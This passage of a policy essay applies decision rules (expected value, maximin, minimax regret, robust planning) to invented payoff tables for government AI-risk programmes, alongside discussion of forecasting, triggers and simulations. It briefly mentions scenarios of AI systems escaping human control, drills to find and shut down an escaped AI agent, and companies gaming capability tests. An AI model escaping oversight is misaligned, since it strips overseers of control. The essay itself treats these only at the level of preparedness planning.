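Forecasts of technology can affect what happens, whereas predicting sea-level rise doesn't make the sea rise faster. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. The industry then used the trend to plan its research, and companies worked to keep up because they expected their rivals to do so. Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

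A forecast of rapid progress in AI could attract the money that makes it happen. A forecast of catastrophe could instead help prevent it by persuading a government to act in time. Critics might then call the forecast wrong, even though it had worked as intended. Planners can reduce this problem by asking for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a serious attack if the government hires inspectors and the chance if it doesn't.

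Using a measurement as a target can also make it unreliable, a problem known as Goodhart's Law. A company has a reason to keep its model's score down if passing a certain score means paying for expensive protections, but it also has a reason to train the model for the test if high scores attract customers.

### Are imperfect triggers still worth having?

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating AI indicators as trip wires that set off a response automatically. They argue that people can't easily specify the right threshold in advance, will dispute what it means when a model reaches it, and can't foresee the circumstances they will have to respond in. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and exhausted tests that researchers meant to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic policy change.

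This is a good argument against a rule that would close every data centre when a score reached 90 per cent, but a weaker one against triggers in general. Governments hadn't promised to do anything when a model passed a bar examination, so their inaction doesn't show that a promise would have failed. The record of companies that did set thresholds is mixed. Sarma and colleagues also recommend milder triggers that would make planners reconsider their assumptions, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or carrying out more than half of AI research.

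The number of Thames Barrier closures in any one year is also a poor measure, and the Environment Agency made it useful by averaging across years. AI planners could combine several indicators instead. As an invented example, suppose each of three independent indicators gives a false alarm in 20 per cent of years and detects a real danger 80 per cent of the time. If planners act only when at least two agree, false alarms fall to about 10 per cent and detection rises to about 90 per cent. Combining three benchmarks that rise and fall together would help much less, so planners would do better to combine a test score with, for example, company records and an incident rate.

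A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. If a measure doubles every four months, a project that takes ten years would have to start when the measure was about a billionth of the dangerous level, too little for any test to detect. The ministers can therefore use an imperfect trigger to decide when to expand their team of inspectors, but should decide about the hospitals without one.

### A record for planners in 2050

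Southend's readings were a century old when the Environment Agency published its plan for the Thames. If the ministers start a yearly record now, their successors will have 25 readings by 2050. To be useful, the record should cover things that will still matter when today's models are obsolete:

- how long companies and governments take, in unannounced drills, to find and shut down an escaped AI agent
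- how many days hospitals, banks and power companies can operate with their AI systems switched off
- serious incidents per million hours of AI agents' work, with a fixed definition of "serious"
- the share of AI research that AI systems carry out, and how often people have to correct it
- computing power, electricity use and spending, including for models that companies never release

The hours of work matter because the number of incidents can rise while the rate falls, if companies run many more agents. Sarma and colleagues want developers to start recording the number and length of experiments that AI agents run, the agents' error rates and their share of the code, in a standard format that regulators could later use. Companies may resist sharing this data, so the law might have to require it.

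The ministers should also pay for an archive of old models, with the software and instructions used to test them. METR couldn't re-test some models because they were no longer available. With an archive, researchers who invent a better test in 2050 could run it on the models of 2026. The archive would need strong security, because some of the models could still be dangerous.

### How to tell whether a measure works

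Researchers could check whether any of these measures predicts harm. For example, they could forecast yearly losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks using only past losses, then again with a capability index added. If the index made the forecasts more accurate for several years running, planners would have a reason to treat it as a baseline for that kind of harm. Otherwise, they would do better to keep counting the losses. Planners would learn little about the risk of extinction from either result.

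They could also compare METR's measurements with companies' records of real work, using the same models each year. A large gap between the two wouldn't matter if it stayed about the same size, because planners could convert one figure into the other, just as engineers can use the height of the sea at Southend to estimate its height at the Barrier. Naam thinks the gap is growing quickly, but the detailed company data he relies on cover less than a year. If independent researchers also found rapid growth over several years, the ministers would have to stop using test scores as a guide to what AI can do in ordinary work.

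## Whether the methods recommend different actions

If ministers can't tell from test scores which future is coming, they will have to choose a programme with several futures in mind. The dispute between expected value, precaution and robust planning would matter much less if every method led to the same programme. A small worked example shows when the methods lead to different programmes.

### Three plans and three futures

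Suppose the ministers have narrowed their choice to three plans. They could carry on as they are, with a small team watching for warning signs. They could build response capacity, with more inspectors, legal power to shut down a data centre, and hospitals that can work without their computers. Or they could set strict limits on how powerful AI systems may become. The table scores each plan in three futures, using invented figures.

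| Plan | Slow progress | Fast and controllable | Fast and uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | 20 | −1,000 |
| Build response capacity | 9 | 18 | −500 |
| Strict limits | 4 | 2 | −100 |

Building capacity reduces the benefits in the two good futures by a tenth and halves the loss in the bad one. Strict limits prevent nine-tenths of the loss but eliminate most of the benefits.

To compare expected values, suppose the two good futures are equally likely and the uncontrolled one has probability p:

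- Carry on: 15(1 − p) − 1,000p
- Build response capacity: 13.5(1 − p) − 500p
- Strict limits: 3(1 − p) − 100p

Carrying on is best if p is below 0.3 per cent, building capacity is best from 0.3 to 2.6 per cent, and strict limits are best above that. Published estimates of AI risk fall in all three ranges, but the comparison is rough because the estimates cover different periods and define the catastrophe differently.

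| Estimate used for p | Carry on | Build capacity | Strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 0.1% | **14.0** | 13.0 | 2.9 |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 11.1 | **11.5** | 2.6 |
| Tournament specialists, 3% | −15.5 | −1.9 | **−0.1** |
| "Concerned" group, 25% | −239 | −115 | **−23** |

Two ministers who both maximise expected value could therefore disagree completely. They might still disagree if they agreed on the probability. Strict limits would be best above 1.2 per cent for a minister who was certain that a controllable future would be slow, but only above 3.8 per cent for one who was certain it would be fast, so the specialists' 3 per cent could support either plan. Someone who considered every loss in the last column ten times as bad would lower both of the original thresholds about tenfold, and would choose strict limits even on the superforecasters' estimate.

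Maximin selects strict limits because their worst result, −100, is better than the worst result of either alternative. Minimax regret also selects strict limits, because their largest regret is 18, compared with 400 for building capacity and 900 for carrying on.

A robust planner might instead require at least 8 points in each good future and a loss of no more than 500 in the bad one. Building capacity is the only plan that meets both requirements, but this result depends heavily on the thresholds. Strict limits would also pass if the minimum in the good futures were 2 points. If the minimum stayed at 8 but the largest acceptable loss were 400, no plan would pass.

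Adaptive planners would object that the table makes the ministers choose only once. Suppose the ministers could build capacity now and impose strict limits after a warning, which had a 60 per cent chance of arriving in time. If we ignore false alarms, their average loss in the uncontrolled future would fall from 500 to 260. This plan would have a higher expected value than immediate limits for any risk up to about 6 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent when they choose only once, so the reliability of the warning could matter as much to the decision as the method used to make it.

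### Adding a future or a plan

Now suppose an adviser points out that strict limits might backfire by driving the best developers to a country with weaker rules, where one loses control of a system it would have handled safely at home. In this future, carrying on scores 10, building capacity scores 9 and strict limits score −1,200.

| Method | Choice with three futures | Choice with the fourth added |
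|---|---|---|
| Expected value, 0.1% risk | Carry on | Carry on, if the backfire is very unlikely |
| Expected value, 5% risk | Strict limits | Strict limits, unless the backfire has more than about a 0.8% chance |
| Maximin | Strict limits | Build capacity |
| Minimax regret | Strict limits | Build capacity |
| The standard above | Build capacity | Build capacity |

Both worst-case rules now lead to building response capacity, and would do so even if the chance of strict limits backfiring were one in a billion. An opponent of strict limits therefore only has to get the backfire scenario included, however unlikely it is. A supporter could respond by adding a scenario in which response capacity causes a disaster. The two sides would then be arguing about which scenarios to include instead of how probable they are.

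*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes this problem in infrastructure planning. Officials like minimax regret partly because it follows a clear procedure and avoids any suggestion that they chose probabilities to favour one company. But Anderson and Zachary argue that it often replaces arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. They show that if planners have n continuous quantities to set, such as spending on n programmes, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. If the ministers were setting only one budget, at most two scenarios would determine its size, even if their staff had written a hundred.

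*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that maximin and minimax regret lead to the same choice only in special cases. Suppose the ministers add a fifth future in which AI kills everyone whatever they do, but strict limits delay it by a few weeks. The first two plans score −5,000 and strict limits score −4,999. Under maximin, the ministers would return to strict limits because its worst score is one point higher. Under minimax regret, they would still build capacity, because their choice makes almost no difference in this future. Anderson and Zachary consider this a good reason to prefer minimax regret.

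Regret has a different weakness: a plan nobody wants can change the choice between the others. Suppose, with the original three futures, a company proposes an all-out race to build powerful AI. It claims the race would score 10 if progress is slow and 500 if AI is fast and controllable, but admits it would score −2,000 if AI is uncontrolled. The ministers reject the race because its largest regret is 1,900. But regret in the fast and controllable future is now measured against the race's 500 points, which raises the largest regret of strict limits from 18 to 498. The largest regret of building capacity rises only from 400 to 482, so the ministers switch to that. Anderson and Zachary warn that companies could exploit this when they submit competing projects. Planners should therefore check whether their choice stays the same when each rejected plan is removed.

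The ministers can make the scenario list less important without agreeing on exact probabilities. Under Anderson and Zachary's method, planners need only say that some scenarios are less likely than others. They then judge each plan by its worst expected result, as under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Suppose the ministers agree that the backfire is at most a tenth as likely as the uncontrolled future. With the four futures, the worst expected result is −1,000 for carrying on, −500 for building capacity and −200 for strict limits, so strict limits again come out best. They remain best unless the ministers think the backfire could be more than about 57 per cent as likely as the uncontrolled future. Advisers can discuss that relative likelihood much more easily than the probability of either future.

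### A trial with government capabilities

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues tested several decision rules on actions a government might need to take in an AI crisis. They used their own scenarios, which they chose for variety rather than likelihood and built from three questions, each with two possible answers, about each of four threats. Eight combinations for each threat would make 32 scenarios, but their library contains 28 or 29 (the paper gives both numbers).

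The researchers then listed 65 capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as cutting off an AI system that people are already using. They assessed a capability in a scenario by asking:

- Does the crisis create a need for it?
- Could a competent government do it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it, because nothing could take its place?
- Is its effect negligible, partial or major?
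- Are its side effects low, significant or severe?

"Low" means that the measure requires only money and effort. "Severe" means that the harm would last for years after the measure ended, or fall on people who faced little of the original risk.

Timing affects these ratings, because shutting down a system is much more useful before it has copied itself. The team therefore went through each crisis step by step and rated a capability's effects at the first point when three conditions were met: the crisis had created a need for it, a well-meaning government would know to use it, and it could reach its target. They wrote down their reasons before giving scores.

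The next table lists the five decision rules, and its last two columns apply them to invented ratings of two measures for an existential crisis. Emergency coordination is rated as having a partial effect and low side effects, while shutting down data centres is rated as having a major effect and significant side effects. The response would fail without either.

| Rule | What a capability must do to pass in a scenario | Coordination | Shutdown |
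|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Meet a need, have at least a partial effect, and have no severe side effects | Pass | Pass |
| Decisive-only | Have a major effect and no severe side effects | Fail | Pass |
| Do-no-harm | Have at least a partial effect and low side effects | Pass | Fail |
| Load-bearing | Have at least a partial effect and no substitute | Pass | Pass |
| Worst-case | Meet the load-bearing test in an existential scenario | Pass | Pass |

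The researchers ranked capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they passed. Most rules produced nearly the same order, with mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The decisive-only rule produced a different order because coordination helped in many crises but rarely changed how they ended. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in just 4 per cent of scenarios (about one), while cutting off a deployed AI system ranked first with 32 per cent (about nine).

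Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this pattern holds up in a larger study, governments could start preparing before they agree on how much risk to accept. That would be useful, but the rules were already similar. Four of the five require at least a partial effect. Do-no-harm is the no-regret rule with a stricter test for side effects, and worst-case is the load-bearing rule applied only to the seven existential scenarios. The one rule that required a major effect changed the order. The researchers describe the load-bearing rule as "minimax", but it doesn't compare the worst outcomes of different plans. The pilot therefore didn't test whether expected value, maximin and minimax regret would agree.

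It also left out costs. A capability that costs £1 million and one that costs £10 billion can receive the same ratings, so the ministers couldn't use the ranking to divide a budget. As cheap first steps, the researchers recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which contacts the government already has with AI companies and foreign regulators.

Some other results may be more useful than the ranking. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated were indispensable. If that is right, buying only the six highest-ranked might achieve very little. If each of the 12 independently had a 95 per cent chance of working (an invented figure), a response with all of them in place would still have only a 54 per cent chance of working. The team also measured the gap between what crises required and what a government could improvise. It was 62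 per cent for loss of control, 57 per cent for concentration of power, 38 per cent for biological attacks and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. The gap was smaller for the last two because existing institutions could do more to respond.

A minister who cares mainly about extinction could look at the capabilities that only the existential scenarios required. In the pilot, these were the abilities to cut off computing power, AI models, deployed systems and infrastructure. They are much closer to the inspectors' powers than to the hospitals' backup systems, although the researchers listed what was needed to respond to a crisis rather than to prevent one.

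All these results are provisional. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and each received at most two ratings, all from the team's own members. They had not yet rated the severity of the cyberattack scenarios, and they say they consider the ranking tentative. Completing the table would require assessing 1,820 combinations of capability and scenario, preferably with several experts for each. The team tried using language models as raters, but say that someone would first have to check the models' ratings against experts' judgements.

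### Policies for any timeline

Sarma and colleagues looked for agreement in another way, by separating policies that would be useful whenever human-level AI arrives from those whose usefulness depends on the date. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI within one to four years, while the median forecast in the latest large expert survey that Sarma's team cites is 2047.

| Policy | When to act |
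|---|---|
| Technical expertise in government, tests of AI systems, tracking of trends, international forums | Now, whatever the timeline |
| Support for AI research, computing infrastructure and training | Continuously, whatever the timeline |
| Measures against dangerous capabilities | When tests reveal the capability, even before anyone deploys it |
| Help for workers who lose their jobs | When economic effects appear, using systems built in advance |
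| Strict safety requirements in the near term | Now, but only if powerful AI is likely to arrive soon |

People who favour early preparation often argue that preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. If powerful AI arrived in the early 2030s and governments weren't ready, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and officials might write rules in a panic. If it didn't arrive until 2050, governments would have paid early for experts and testing centres that they could still use.

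Sarma and colleagues think this argument underestimates the harm of preparing too much. Badly designed rules could favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open-source developers, and stop people from using AI for defence. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions people never pursued. The argument could also justify almost any safety budget, since someone can always point to a catastrophe that a little more money might prevent.

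They recommend beginning with policies that don't depend on the date. This is sensible, but "whatever the timeline" is too strong, because a testing centre that takes five years to build won't help if the dangerous system arrives in three. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of their recommended preparations might not be ready under the shortest timelines, and say that governments should start immediately with whatever they can finish quickly.

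Sorting policies by date also leaves out whether people can control powerful AI, which mattered most in the worked table. Carrying on was the best plan in both controllable futures, whether progress was slow or fast. A minister who knew exactly when powerful AI would arrive would still need to know whether people could control it. Continuous support for AI research, in the second row of Sarma's sorting, is a safe choice for someone who mainly worries about falling behind other countries, but someone who fears losing control might say that depends on whether safety research keeps up.

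Other planners have looked for actions that would help in several futures. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) examined how different combinations of faster growth, inequality and job losses would affect American public debt, and concluded that policies robust to different scenarios would be especially valuable. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that 46 leaders from AI companies, unions and other organisations met in Washington in July 2026. They mapped two very different AI futures and worked backwards to actions worth taking that year in either. Both projects concentrated on the economy, so a policy that did well in their scenarios could still fail in a catastrophe.

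### Computer simulations of AI policy

In the RAND study *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) used Robust Decision Making with a model of the economy. He tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for horizontal automation, which gives machines tasks that people used to do, and vertical automation, which improves machines at tasks they already do. He ran the packages through thousands of scenarios that differed in how fast automation spread, how much it raised productivity, and how far tasks depended on each other.

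Sytsma judged the packages by their effects on income growth and inequality, by their regret, and by how often they achieved a desired result. The best packages all included strong incentives for vertical automation, whichever objective he used. The best policy for horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard it was to automate new tasks and how quickly automation would spread anyway. He suggests strongly encouraging vertical automation and moderately restraining horizontal automation to keep growth near its historical rate while managing inequality.

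This study shows how planners who have a model can use the method. They can adopt the part of the policy on which the measures agree, then study the two uncertainties on which the rest depends. But the study is about growth and inequality, and all its results come from one model. Vertical automation probably does well partly because it can raise output without taking new tasks away from workers. If some scenarios had included a system that escaped human control, incentives to make existing automation more powerful might have looked much less safe.

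RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* shows how much an omitted future can matter. It simulates the economy from 2025 to 2045 in a world that adopts AI agents and in one that limits AI to tools. The economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points faster a year on average and is nearly four times as large by 2045. (A steady gap of that size would make it only about twice as large, so some very fast-growing simulations may account for much of the difference.) The study assumes that people solve the problems of AI safety, which is like deleting the uncontrolled future from the worked table. Carrying on would then be best in every remaining future, so an expected-value planner and a maximin planner would both choose it.

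Simulations can still help planners find unexpected side effects. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that simulation is valuable for this rather than for prediction, and calls it one of the most underused tools in AI governance. But the ministers need some evidence that the simulated side effects resemble real ones. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 35 studies that used language models to simulate people or institutions. In 15 of them, the only support for the results was that they looked plausible.

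Le and colleagues therefore built a test from real policies, including the American controls on exports of advanced chips to China that began in October 2022. They gave the simulator only records from before a decision, and it predicted whether the policy would pass, which groups it would affect, and whether each would gain or lose. They trained on policies from before 2024 and tested on later ones, with 679 cases labelled by people. A model trained on the records predicted the effects on different groups best. Dividing the work among separate agents that simulated companies and governments did not improve on those predictions, but it did make it easier to see how alliances might form.

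A simulator that passed this test could help the ministers predict who would oppose strict limits, or which companies might move abroad. It couldn't fill in the worked table, because the test scores whether a group gains or loses but not by how much. The test also relies on past policies, none of which led to an AI catastrophe.

### When agreement is evidence

The choice of rule often matters less than it does in the worked table. Anderson and Zachary tested this with two equally likely scenarios and three options, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when minimising the worst cost and 0.329 when using minimax regret. Always choosing the option with the lowest expected cost gives 0.325, the lowest possible average, while choosing at random gives 0.5. The rules give similar results here because the scenarios have similar stakes. In the AI table, the largest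 loss is fifty times the largest gain and its probability is disputed, so the rules will probably recommend different actions.

In climate policy, the choice of decision rule can change the recommended action. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) combines two of the methods. It uses expected value to find a good policy within each of 100 model structures from published work, then chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all 100. Concern for robustness led to faster emissions cuts. AI planners have no comparable collection of models, but they could use the same two steps with a handful of models.

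Planners who measure robustness in different ways can also disagree. After other studies found that different measures could rank the same options differently, *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) worked out conditions under which the measures agree and tested those conditions on cases from Australia, Italy and the Netherlands. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) suggests checking the choice made under one rule by the standards of another. In the worked table, a minister who builds capacity gives up only 1 point of expected value if the sceptics are right about the risk, while one who imposes strict limits gives up 11. If the concerned group is right, the minister who builds capacity gives up 92 points more than the one who imposes strict limits.

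When methods agree, it may be because the decision was easy. Suppose the ministers could carry on as they are but keep an up-to-date list of whom to call in an AI emergency, at almost no cost. This plan might score 10, 20 and −990. It is never worse than carrying on without the list and is better in one future, so no sensible rule would rank it lower. The ministers should make the list, but the methods' agreement on it doesn't help them decide whether to impose strict limits. Many "no-regret" policies are of this kind, especially those that need little money and harm nobody. A better test is whether the methods still agree on the expensive measures once the cheap ones are left out.

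They should also check whether the methods are independent. Rules that share most of their conditions will often produce similar rankings, as in the capability pilot. Maximin and minimax regret may agree only because the same scenario determines both results. If every method uses scores from one model, a mistake in that model will affect them all.

Agreement on a costly plan is more informative when the rules differ and the plan isn't the obvious winner. With all four futures on the list, suppose the ministers put the chance of the uncontrolled future at 1 per cent and consider the backfire very unlikely. Expected value, maximin, minimax regret and the planner's standard would then all lead to building capacity, although it isn't the best plan in any of the futures. Their agreement would be a strong reason to choose it if the scores were right. The ministers could test the scores by asking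 teams to write their own futures and score the plans without seeing each other's work.
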